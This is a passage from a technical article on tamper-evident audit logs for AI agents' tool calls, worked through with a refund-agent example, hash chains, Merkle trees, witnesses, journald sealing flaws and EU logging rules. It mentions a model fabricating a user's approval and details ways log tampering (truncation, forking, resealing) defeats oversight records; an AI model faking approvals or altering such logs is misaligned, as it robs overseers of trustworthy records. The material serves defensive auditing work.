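The approval field should identify the message or rule that permitted the call. In aiAuthZ, for example, each user signs every message with a message authentication code that covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use number. Each tool call must then cite the latest verified message, so a model can't create an approval merely by writing, as in claim E, that the user gave one. But the gateway holds the users' keys and could forge these codes, as Kodathala acknowledges, so they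 prove nothing to an outsider who distrusts the operator. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and exceptions as separate events, with their reasons and scope.

### One form for hashing, and the original bytes

Many tools exchange data as JSON, a text format of named values, and the same data can be written as different JSON text. A harness might send `{"order": 1057, "amount": 90.0}`, and a database might later return `{"amount":90,"order":1057}`. The order number and amount are the same, but the hashes differ, so an auditor would see a false alarm.

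RFC 8785, a specification from 2020, avoids this by defining a single canonical form for JSON. It sorts the names, removes unnecessary spaces and writes every number and character in one prescribed way. Both texts above become `{"amount":90,"order":1057}`. Sharif allows only this form, because two programs that use different rules would compute different hashes for the same record.

The harness needs to keep the exact bytes it sent and received, even if it also records the canonical form. RFC 8785 treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can't represent every large whole number. The order numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 therefore have the same canonical form unless the harness writes them as text. Some malformed JSON is also ambiguous. If a request contains `"amount":90` and then `"amount":900`, one program may read the first value and another the second. The harness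 could then log 90 dollars while the provider pays 900, and the auditor would need the original bytes to see why. Results such as web pages and images aren't JSON, so the harness has to hash their raw bytes.

The shop can store the raw bytes of the arguments and the result, put their hashes in the record, and use the canonical form for the record itself.

### Recording a call before and after it runs

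A harness that writes one record after each call leaves no record of a call that never returns. If the harness had crashed while waiting in R3, the log would end at R2, even though the provider might have paid 90 dollars. If the harness wrote only before each call, R3 and R5 would look the same, because both ask for a refund of 90 dollars on order 1057.

The harness therefore needs two entries for every call that changes something:

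1. Before the call, it writes an intent record with the tool, the exact arguments, the approval and a unique reference, and waits until storage confirms the write.
2. It sends the request with that reference.
3. When a reply arrives or the time runs out, it writes an outcome record that points to the intent record.

In the refund example, R0 to R7 each stand for an intent record and an outcome record. For R3, the intent record proves that the harness was about to request a refund, and the outcome record shows that no answer arrived within the time limit. From these, the auditor can see that the result is unknown and find the reference to look up in the provider's ledger. If a crash leaves an intent record without an outcome record, the auditor should treat the result of that call as unknown too. Once the ledger shows what happened, the harness should add the answer in a new record and leave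 the old one unchanged.

An intent record also helps with compaction. Before the model writes the summary, Anthropic's client library removes a call still waiting for its result. The intent record remains in the log, so the harness can warn the agent before it repeats the request. Many payment providers also accept a reference that lets them recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

Recording intent before acting requires an extra write and a decision about what to do when the log is unavailable. The harness should refuse to issue a refund until it can write the intent record, but it could reasonably let a search go ahead. The delay is small. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds per record, including a signature. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a gateway decision, in a test where model calls took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

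Sharif's draft gained a version of this rule in August 2026, after developers pointed out that a log written entirely afterwards can't prove that a policy check came before the action. Each record now has a label showing whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that moves money or changes external data.

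In a record written before the action, the status "success" means only that a policy check allowed the action, so a program that counts every "success" would count R3 as a completed refund. Someone could also write a record after the action and label it as written before, and the file alone might not reveal this. Sending the intent record to a separate machine before the call would give some outside evidence of the order.

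### The standing of Sharif's draft

Developers can borrow fields from Sharif's Internet-Draft, but following it doesn't amount to meeting an accepted standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, and the IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. The header of the 19 August 2026 version, which expires on 19 February 2027, lists the standards track as its goal. However, the IETF's page for the March version listed the draft as an individual submission with no publication stream, intended status or responsible area director. Sharif works for a company called CyberSecAI, and the draft takes its trust levels from another of his proposals.

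### Storing large results

Some results are too large for the log. Sharif advises keeping each record below 64 kilobytes and has validators reject any above 256 kilobytes. A few emails with attachments would exceed the higher limit. The harness can store each large result in a separate file named after its hash and put only the hash and size in the record. An auditor can then check the file against the record.

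This also saves space. If the agent reads the refund policy ten times and the policy hasn't changed, all ten records can point to one file. The records themselves are small. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would generate 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of them a year, before compression.

Keeping the contents apart from the log also makes deletion easier. A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, and the shop can delete a file without removing the record that points to it. But the hash remains, and someone may be able to work out short or predictable data from it.

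### Why a plain hash does not hide a phone number

A hash of the content can still reveal the original data if there are few enough possible inputs, because anyone with the hash can guess the input and check the guess. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries 100 million per second needs at most 100 seconds to find the one that matches. Sharif writes that a hash of the content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is true only in the sense that nobody can run SHA-256 backwards.

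The arguments of a refund are even easier to guess. With four-digit order numbers and amounts up to 200 dollars, there are 9,000 × 20,000 = 180 million combinations, which the same computer could try in less than two seconds. A long email is much safer because nobody can guess its exact wording.

A keyed hash such as HMAC prevents this, because nobody can test guesses about the content m without the secret key k. But the auditor needs k to check a record, and can then test guesses about every other record that uses it. A safer method is to draw a new random value r for each item, store r beside the content, and put H(r, m) in the record. The shop can then give an auditor r and m for one item without exposing the rest. If the shop deletes both, nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses. However, identical results no longer have identical hashes, so the shop loses the space saving.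 It could use plain hashes for public documents such as the refund policy and random values for anything about a customer.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Later sections explain how each record's hash can cover the one before it, so that changing any record breaks the chain. An erasure must not look like tampering.

Kodathala's solution computes the chain over hashes of the content and the gateway's decisions, not over the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted content, keeps the row, marks it as redacted and logs the redaction as a new event. The chain still verifies because nothing it covers has changed. However, if the remaining content hashes are plain, someone could still guess short contents and check their guesses against the hashes, so the erasure would be incomplete.

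Kodathala calls the method crypto-erasure, though the term usually means destroying an encryption key. In the usual version, the harness encrypts the content m with the customer's own key kᵢ, giving the ciphertext c = Enc(kᵢ, m), and puts H(c) in the record. To erase the customer's data, the shop destroys kᵢ. The remaining ciphertext still matches H(c), but nobody can read it, and H(c) doesn't help anyone guess m. Destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable, which clearing a database column would not do. This requires a separate key for each customer or record. aiAuthZ encrypts its stored content under one master key, so destroying that key would make every customer's data unreadable.

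Sharif replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, time and links, and stores the hash of the original. The next record's link doesn't match the tombstone, so the checking program has to accept the stored hash instead. Anyone who can write to the log could therefore replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone that cites privacy law, and the chain doesn't cover the stated reason for the deletion. aiAuthZ adds each redaction to the chain, which makes such a replacement harder to hide. Sharif also suggests keeping a plain hash of the deleted content in the tombstone, which may let someone guess what the shop was supposed to erase.

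Whichever method the shop uses, erasure limits what an auditor can check afterwards. If the shop erases the arguments and result of R5, the remaining fields still show that the agent made a refund call at a certain time and that the recorder marked it a success. They no longer show the order or the amount, so they can't refute claim C. An auditor could get the details from the provider's ledger, but could match them to the original hash only if the harness had used a method that still allows such a match and somebody could reproduce the exact bytes. Erasure most affects claims that something never happened, because once even one refund's arguments are erased, the log alone can't prove that the agent never refunded a particular order.

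The shop should therefore keep the tool's name, the status and the time outside the erasable part, as long as they contain no personal data. Unless the law requires erasure, it should also avoid erasing a record while an agent is still working from a summary of it, because the agent may then act on a claim that nobody can check.

### Logging duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the original text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it.

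Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or any other protection against alteration. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight.

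*Article 19* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers log retention by providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name. They must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

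These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them and cites delays in preparing technical standards as one of the reasons. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, they will start on 2 August 2028. Refunds at an online shop don't obviously fall under either annex, so the refund agent would probably be exempt.

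Sharif's draft is a poor guide to these rules. It still gives August 2026 as the start date, attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, and describes Article 12(2) as requiring systems to follow recognised standards, which is not in the legal text. It also lists the fields for biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system. It recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for 12 months, twice the legal minimum. For a refund agent, a more useful retention period would last until the customer or bank can no longer dispute the payment, because the shop may need R3 and R5 until then.

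## Chaining the records with hashes

A hash chain reveals deletions that separate hashes would miss, because each hash in it also covers the hash before it.

### Appending and verifying

The rule for the chain is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is record number i in canonical form, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the record before it and H is the hash function. R0 has no predecessor, so the harness uses a fixed starting value in its place. A hash of the run's identifier works well, because it ties the chain to that run.

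To append a record, the harness:

1. takes the latest hash hᵢ₋₁ and the next number i
2. writes the new record in canonical form
3. computes hᵢ
4. stores the record and hᵢ, and keeps hᵢ for the next record.

To verify the log, the auditor:

1. begins with the same starting value
2. checks that the record numbers have no gaps
3. recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one
4. compares the last hash with a copy that nobody who can edit the log could have changed.

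The inputs to H need clear boundaries. If the harness joined them as plain text, record 1 with the content "12 pending" and record 11 with the content "2 pending" would both end in "112 pending", and after the same previous hash they would get the same hash. A canonical encoding with named fields prevents this. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a system that checks a robot's actions against a signed mission, also puts a fixed tag in front of everything it hashes. Missions and audit records get different tags, so nobody can pass off the hash of one as the hash of the other.

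Only one process should append at a time, because if two tool calls finish together and both writers use the same hᵢ₋₁, the chain splits by accident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logger for AI agents that sends every record through a single writer. The logger can also label calls that ran at the same time, because the chain fixes only the order in which the recorder wrote them.

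### The refund run in a toy chain

A toy function shows how this works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Each record is reduced to one number, such as the 14 open requests in R0. The function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record's number and keeps the remainder after division by 997:

h = (31 × previous h + record's number) mod 997

The starting value is 0. For simplicity, the function leaves out the position i.

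| Record | Its number | Before taking the remainder | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| R1 | 200 | 634 | 634 |
| R2 | 180 | 19,834 | 891 |
| R3 | 90 | 27,711 | 792 |
| R4 | 404 | 24,956 | 31 |
| R5 | 90 | 1,051 | 54 |
| R6 | 2 | 1,676 | 679 |
| R7 | 12 | 21,061 | 124 |

R3 and R5 have the same number but different hashes, because different records came before them.

Suppose someone changes R6 from 2 to 0, so that the log agrees with claim D that there were no chargeback emails. The hash of R6 becomes 677, and the last hash becomes 62 instead of 124. If the stored hashes haven't been updated, the auditor finds the first mismatch at R6. Swapping R4 and R5 instead would make the last hash 264, and deleting R5 would make it 952.

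The toy function is not secure. Someone who changes R6 to 0 can also change R7 from 12 to 74, which makes the last hash 124 again. Finding the 74 takes a minute with a calculator. With SHA-256, finding such a replacement is infeasible in practice.

### Changes that leave the chain valid

Cutting records off the end is called truncation. Without R6 and R7, the log is a valid chain ending in 54, just as it was when the harness had written only six records. Cutting off R5 as well leaves a valid chain ending in 31. That log stops after the timeout and the failed lookup, so an auditor who trusted it would conclude that claim C is correct and the shop still owes the customer 90 dollars.

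Someone who can write to the whole log can change a record and recompute the later hashes without knowing any secret. If they change R6 to 0, they replace the hashes 679 and 124 with 677 and 62. Every hash in the new log matches, so the auditor has no reason to prefer 124 to 62 unless 124 is also stored outside the log.

The shop could keep both versions. In a chargeback dispute, it might show the bank the chain that ends in 62 and its own auditor the one that ends in 124. The two logs are identical up to R5 and then fork. Both chains pass the check, so the bank and the auditor discover the fork only if they compare their last hashes. Outside witnesses, which a later section covers, make that comparison routine.

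Chaining doesn't make a record accurate either. If the mail tool had wrongly reported 0 messages in R6, the genuine chain would have ended in 62. An intruder who takes over the harness can also add false records and chain them correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise to protect only what the recorder wrote before the break-in, a limit they take from Schneier and Kelsey's work in the 1990s.

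### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

The simplest remedy, known as anchoring, is to regularly send the latest hash to a place that nobody with edit access to the log can change. After R7, the harness would send a message with the run's identifier, the record number 7 and the hash 124. An auditor who holds this message will reject a log that ends in hash 62 or stops at record 5. If the only anchor is the hash 31, sent after R4, the auditor can vouch for R0 to R4 but not for later records.

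The interval between anchors limits how much someone can change unseen. R5 is timestamped 14:06. If the harness anchors on the hour, an intruder who gets in at 14:50 can rewrite R5 and recompute the chain, and the 15:00 anchor will match the false version. For an agent that writes 10,000 records a day at a steady rate, hourly anchors leave up to about 417 records exposed. The shop could anchor immediately after every refund and once an hour otherwise. The hourly message should go out even when there are no new records, so that a missing message serves as a warning.

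Anchoring works under several conditions:

- The hash leaves the machine before anyone alters the records.
- The person altering the log can't also alter the anchor.
- The auditor knows which anchors belong to which log.
- Somebody still has the records, since a hash can reveal a loss but can't restore what is gone.

If an intruder has recomputed the whole chain, a mismatch shows only that something changed after the last matching anchor. The auditor needs another copy of the log to find out what changed.

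Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their records to a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries no single party can change. Their recorder publishes one 32-byte value there for every 100 events. From transactions on a test network, they estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. The full system adds a median of about 48 microseconds to each event. On synthetic workloads, it caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork without a false alarm. This result follows almost directly from the mathematics once an anchor exists, so it is little evidence of how well the system detects changes made inside an unfinished batch.

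The refund run would start and finish within one such batch. Its eight calls produce 16 entries, one before and one after each call, and the recorder would wait for other runs to supply the remaining 84. Anchoring each event separately would cost about 100 times as much, but still only a quarter of a cent per event, which is little compared with a $90 refund.

Most shops won't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed on one in advance. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. Those parties must still learn from another source which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and they still need the records themselves, which the blockchain doesn't hold. For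 the refund agent, regular messages to an outside auditor would probably be enough.

### Signing the latest hash

The harness can also sign the latest hash, along with the run's identifier, the record number and the time, so that an intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for 62. Moving the key to a separate signing device prevents its theft, but someone who controls the harness may still be able to ask the device to sign 62. To prevent this, the device would have to remember that it has already signed 124 for record 7 and refuse to sign 62.

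Signatures alone don't stop truncation. If the harness signs after every record, it has also signed 54 at record 5. An intruder can cut off R6 and R7 and present the shorter log with this older, genuine signature. The time in the signature may reveal the truncation, but only if the auditor knows when the harness should have signed next.

The shop holds the signing key, so it could sign both versions of its log. If the two readers then compare their signed copies, they will have two valid signatures for record 7, one on 124 and one on 62. Together, these prove to any outsider that the key holder signed two different histories. Message authentication codes can't provide this proof, because anyone who can check one can also forge one.

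### Keys that the harness replaces and destroys

An ordinary key stolen today also works on last month's records. Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, addressed this by changing the key as time passes. The harness starts with a secret key k₀ and computes each new key from the old one with a one-way function F:

kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)

After computing kᵢ₊₁ from kᵢ, the logger destroys kᵢ. An intruder who finds k₆ can compute k₇ and all later keys, but can't work backwards to k₅. The auditor keeps k₀ on another machine and can compute every later key from k₀.

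Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined this idea with a hash chain. In simplified form, the harness computes a code MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ) for each record and then replaces the key. Suppose an intruder takes over the harness just after R5, when it holds only k₆. Changing R3 would change the hashes of R3, R4 and R5, and the intruder would need k₃, k₄ and k₅ to compute new codes for them. The harness has already destroyed these keys, so the intruder can't alter any of the first six records without detection.

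The intruder can still delete R5 and leave R0 to R4 with their genuine codes. Ma and Tsudik (2009), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, named this the truncation attack. Schneier and Kelsey's design has the machine write a closing record when a log ends normally, so a log without one is suspicious. But a crash also leaves a log without a closing record, and an intruder can easily cause or fake a crash.

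Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep one running code for the whole log instead of a separate code for each record. In its simplest form, the rule is

uᵢ = H(uᵢ₋₁, MAC(kᵢ, rᵢ))

and each new value overwrites the one before. After R5, the harness holds only u₅. To present a log that ends at R4, the intruder would need u₄, which the harness has overwritten. Nobody can recover it from u₅, and computing it afresh requires the destroyed keys. The auditor, who has k₀, computes u₄ from the shortened log and sees that it doesn't match the u₅ on the machine. If the intruder deletes u₅ too, the log has no valid code at all.

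The drawback is that the auditor has to process the whole log from the beginning and can't tell from a mismatch which record is wrong. A single damaged record also makes the entire log fail the check.

These schemes all depend on the harness destroying its old keys. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, point out that secure erasure is hard enough to be a research topic of its own. A backup or virtual machine snapshot may still contain k₃ or u₄ long after the harness has overwritten them, and an intruder who finds either key regains the ability that erasing it was meant to remove. The schemes also do little to restrain the shop itself, which could copy k₀ before the run begins and forge any record later.

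### The sealing feature in systemd's journal

Many Linux distributions run their services under systemd, whose logging component, journald, can "seal" its log files with keys that change over time. The feature is off until an administrator creates the keys. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a project that uses sealing to protect audit logs from attackers with full control of a machine.

Journald divides time into fixed periods of, for example, 15 minutes. At the end of each period, it appends a seal, a message authentication code over everything since the previous seal. It then computes the next key and erases the old one. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine and can use it to compute the key for any period without computing all the earlier ones. Records from the current period are unprotected, because an intruder can find that period's key on the machine.

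The underlying cryptography has a security proof, but Dörre and Ottenhues found three ways to defeat the feature in version 252. All three came from how journald used the keys and checked the files.

The verification program rejected a seal if the records under it were newer than the seal's period, but not if they were older. An intruder could therefore change an old record and reseal it with the current key, which defeated the purpose of the feature. If the refund agent's log had been in the journal, someone who broke in at 16:00 could have changed R5, written at 14:06, and the check would have passed. The proposed repair adds a short check that every record's time falls within the period of its seal.

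**Truncation.** When a period passed without any records, journald changed the key but wrote no seal. An intruder could therefore delete the last few sealed periods, and the gap would look like a time when nothing was logged. Journald could also write several seals in one period, for instance when the machine shut down, and an intruder could remove all but the first. Dörre and Ottenhues recommended writing exactly one seal per period, even an empty one. They did not settle whether the program would notice a gap between one log file and the next.

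A journal file contains indexes for fast searching, but the seals don't cover them. The verification program checked these indexes only in part, so an intruder could hide some records from a filtered view without removing them from the file. An auditor who filtered the log by a name pattern to find refund calls might then miss R5, even though the file had passed verification. Reading the complete log avoids this problem.

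Dörre and Ottenhues noticed a related weakness in how journald displays times. A program can attach its own time to a record, and most output formats show that time instead of journald's, even though the verification program doesn't check it. An auditor reconstructing the order of R4 and R5 should therefore use the sequence numbers or journald's own clock.

It is hard to tell whether all these flaws have been fixed. According to their entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, systemd's developers denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the US government's page on the hidden records, marks the finding as disputed. Even so, the notes for a test release of systemd 255 announced that journald now seals exactly once per period and marks new files accordingly. This closely matches the proposed fix for truncation, although the notes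 don't mention the flaw.

It is less certain whether the forging flaw has been fixed. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31439* (2023), a copy of the flaw's catalogue entry, links to a proposed change in systemd's code. Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* still lists every current Debian release as vulnerable, including the development version with systemd 262. An open entry for a disputed flaw may mean only that nobody has recorded a fix. Anyone who wants to rely on sealing should test whether the verification program detects an old record that has been altered and resealed with the current key.

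A wrong clock at startup can cause problems even for a log that nobody has tampered with. In the mailing-list reply *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, systemd developer Lennart Poettering explains that if the clock jumps forward, journald computes as many new keys as it needs. If the clock jumps back, journald has probably already erased the key for the earlier time and can't recreate it. He suggests that the machine should get the correct time before it starts saving the journal to disk.

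Ordinary bugs can have similar effects. In Debian's *Bug#1091636*, a user who seals the logs on all his servers reported that journald often failed to add the final seal when it closed a file. On some machines this happened almost daily. Verification still passed most of the time. Debian later closed the report as of version 257-1. An auditor who sees a missing final seal can't tell from the file alone whether a bug or an intruder caused it, but a hash stored on another machine would help.

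### False alarms after a format change

A hash covers exact bytes, so a change in how software writes records can look like tampering. Suppose an update makes the harness store money in cents instead of dollars, and the new verification program converts the old records before hashing them. The 200 in R1 becomes 20,000, the 180 in R2 becomes 18,000, and the 90 in R3 and R5 becomes 9,000. The toy chain then ends in 590 instead of 124, although nobody has altered the log. The same would happen on a real chain if the program added a new field with a default value, such as the currency, before hashing.

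To prevent this, the verification program should hash each record exactly as the harness stored it and convert it only afterwards. Each record should also include its format version, and the program should keep the rules for all earlier versions. R0 to R7 would then remain version 1, and the first record in cents would be version 2. Nobody should convert old records and rebuild the chain, because the result would be indistinguishable from a rewritten log and wouldn't match the anchors.

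The hash has to cover the version number of the record's format. Otherwise, someone could relabel a record in dollars as one in cents, and 90 dollars would become 90 cents without any change to the hash. Chepuri and Srivastava include the version in the encoding they hash, so that nobody can change the format unnoticed. A protected version number also stops an intruder from marking a new file as an old one to get it checked under weaker rules. This matters for journald, which doesn't require one seal per period in files from before version 255.

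A verification program will eventually encounter a version of the record format that it doesn't know. systemd's *Journal File Format* uses flags at the start of each file to mark changes as compatible or incompatible. A program reading the file continues if it finds an unknown flag for a compatible change, but stops and prompts the user to update if the change is incompatible. Programs that write to the file must refuse to write in both cases.

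Continuing past an unknown format change is riskier when checking integrity than when reading, because a change that leaves a file readable may still add a rule about seals. An outside developer might not know about the rule, since the document's list of flags lacks the one that marks once-per-period sealing, and the document says that only systemd's code is authoritative. When the shop's auditor program meets an unknown version, it should therefore report that it could not check the record, and count it as neither intact nor altered.

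## Merkle trees, signed checkpoints and outside witnesses

Suppose the customer's bank asks the shop to prove that R5 is in the log. With a hash chain, the shop must hand over the hash before R5, R5 and every later record, because the bank must recompute every link to reach the final hash. In the refund run, that is two later records. If an agent writes 10,000 records a day, a year-old record is followed by 3.65 million others. The shop could keep the later contents private by building the chain over hashes of the records, but the bank would still need 3.65 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 117 megabytes.

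*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes as a tree because a hash chain can require large proofs. For a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a chain might need an 800-megabyte proof, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

### Building the tree

A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This last hash, the root, fixes every record and its position. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses a form of the tree that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define exactly. The hash of a record r, called a leaf, is

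L(r) = H(0x00, r)

and the inner node above a left hash a and a right hash b is

N(a, b) = H(0x01, a, b)

where 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes in front of the data. For a log of n records, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. The root is then N applied to the root of the first k records and the root of the remaining n − k. Eight records split into four and four, six into four and two, and seven into four and three. The shape depends only on n, so two programs that follow the rule always build the same tree.

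The prefixes stop anyone from passing off an inner node as a record. Without them, the node above R4 and R5 would be H(a, b), which is also the hash of a record containing the 64 bytes of a and b. Someone could prove that the log contains this 64-byte record, although the harness never wrote it. The bytes would look random, so a program expecting a refund record would probably reject them, but a log that accepts arbitrary data has no such safeguard.

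The toy numbers from the hash chain also work for a tree. Each record's number serves as its own leaf hash, and an inner node is

N(a, b) = (31a + b + 1) mod 997

where the added 1 stands for the prefix. The refund run then gives this tree:

```
                     749
             /                \
          432                  317
        /     \              /     \
     635       686        651       75
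    /   \     /   \      /   \     /  \
   14   200  180   90  404   90   2    12
   R0   R1   R2    R3  R4    R5   R6   R7
```

### Proving that a record is in the log

An inclusion proof consists of the hashes the bank needs to get from one record to the root. For R5, these are the hash of R4 (404), the node above R6 and R7 (75), and the node above R0 to R3 (432). The shop also sends R5 and its position, which determines whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The bank, which already has the root 749, computes:

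1. N(404, 90) = 651, the node above R4 and R5
2. N(651, 75) = 317, the node above R4 to R7
3. N(432, 317) = 749, the root.

If the shop claimed that R5 was a refund of 80 dollars, the same steps would give 641, 7 and 439, and the bank would reject the proof. With SHA-256, the three hashes in the proof take up 96 bytes, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash.

| Records in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most |
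|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 4 hashes, 128 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 11 hashes, 352 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 21 hashes, 672 bytes |

### Proving that the log only grew

A consistency proof, the last column of the table, shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. Suppose the shop's auditor kept the root from when the log held six records, which is N(432, 651) = 86. To show that the log of eight extends it, the shop sends three hashes: the node above R0 to R3 (432), the node above R4 and R5 (651), and the node above R6 and R7 (75). The auditor uses them to compute both roots:

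1. N(432, 651) = 86, the old root
2. N(651, 75) = 317, the node above R4 to R7
3. N(432, 317) = 749, the new root.

The hashes 432 and 651 appear in both calculations, so both logs begin with the same six records. If the shop had changed R5 to 80 dollars in the meantime, the auditor would need 651 to reproduce the old root and 641 to reproduce the new one, but a proof can include only one of them.

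The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the six records and doesn't need to. Crosby and Wallach point out that the unchanged hashes still commit the operator to the contents of the skipped records, so a later request for any of them would expose an alteration. But an operator who knows that nobody will check a record or a root can change it without being caught.

### Checkpoints and split histories

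Both proofs depend on a root that the reader already has. The operator provides it in a checkpoint, a signed statement that names the log and gives its size and current root. The common text format puts these on three lines, with the signatures underneath:

```
shop.example/refund-agents
8
749
```

The size matters because it determines the shape of the tree. A signed root also commits the shop to every earlier record, so an auditor can discard the old checkpoint after verifying a consistency proof and accepting the new one.

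Like signatures on a hash chain, checkpoints alone don't stop the shop from forking its log. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that a log's operator may gain from entering something today and removing it tomorrow. If the shop gives the bank a version in which R6 shows that no chargeback emails were found, the node above R6 and R7 is 13 instead of 75, and the root is 687 instead of 749. The two logs are identical up to R5, so the shop can give both readers a valid consistency proof from the old root 86. It can also give the bank a valid inclusion proof for the false R6.

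Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency, where a misbehaving log can show inconsistent views to different readers. They advise treating each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy outside their specification. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a checkpoint immediately pass it on to several auditors, who compare the checkpoints they hold. The bank and the auditor would then find two signed roots for a log of size 8. But this comparison depends on readers contacting one another, and banks don't normally exchange data with a shop's auditor, so it may never happen.

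### How witnesses prevent a split

A witness makes the comparison before the reader sees the checkpoint. For each log, it remembers the latest checkpoint it has accepted. When the shop has a new one:

1. The shop sends it to the witness with a consistency proof from the checkpoint the witness accepted last.
2. The witness checks the shop's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint and returns its own signature with the time.
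4. The shop attaches this signature to the checkpoint and gives both to its readers.

A witness that has signed 749 for size 8 will refuse to sign 687 for the same size. The shop could still get one witness to sign 749 and another to sign 687, since each compares a new checkpoint only with those it has already received. Readers therefore need signatures from several witnesses on the same checkpoint.

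If there are M witnesses and every reader requires signatures from q of them, any two sets of q witnesses share at least 2q − M members. Sigsum is a public log for signatures, and Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes a rule that requires two of three named witnesses to sign. At least 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 witness must then have signed both of any two checkpoints that readers accept, so readers can accept conflicting histories only if that witness breaks the rules. The log also keeps working if one witness is offline. If readers require only three of ten signatures, the formula gives −4, and two separate groups of honest witnesses could sign different histories. If the bank accepts three of ten, the auditor must require eight to guarantee an overlap.

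A new witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with, so its first signature confirms only that the checkpoint existed when the witness signed it. Witnesses also don't examine the records. A witness for a log of device software can't tell whether the software is legitimate, according to transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs.

Truncation is also still possible, because the witness signatures on an old checkpoint remain valid. The bank can guard against it by asking a witness for the latest checkpoint, or by rejecting any checkpoint older than the shop's promised publishing interval.

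### Certificate Transparency and the flipped bit

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees at large scale for years. A website's certificate is a signed statement from a certification authority about which public key belongs to the site. If an authority issues one to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Site owners can look in public logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs don't prevent wrongful issuance or impersonation. The first specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013. RFC 9162, by Laurie and colleagues, officially replaces it, although its status is experimental.

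One of these logs, DigiCert's Yeti 2022, failed in June 2021. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Google's monitoring detected the problem on 30 June and that others reported it too. One bit had flipped in the leaf hash of the certificate at position 65,562,066. The certificate was intact, but its correct hash no longer led to the signed root. Nobody could repair the log, because that would have required finding data that hashes to the damaged value.

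Monitors caught the error by downloading the certificates and recomputing the root from them. Every root signed after the bit flipped was computed from the same wrong hash, so consistency proofs would not have revealed the error and a witness would have kept signing. Someone with access to the records in an agent's log therefore also needs to rebuild the tree regularly, or a damaged hash could go unnoticed until a dispute.

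Most failures of certificate logs seem to be accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log. The most common known causes are delayed merging of new entries into the tree and unsuitable storage, with six cases each. Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays and only one to a security compromise. In four of the fatal cases, the log had issued inconsistent signed roots, as a deliberately forked log would. The shop could also issue inconsistent roots if it restored its log from last night's backup and carried on from there. Before restarting, the harness should get the latest checkpoint from its witnesses and confirm that the restored log reaches it.

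When a certificate log is damaged beyond repair, its operator replaces it with a new one. The shop could do the same, as long as it keeps the damaged log and puts that log's last checkpoint in the first record of the new one.

### Current software and standards

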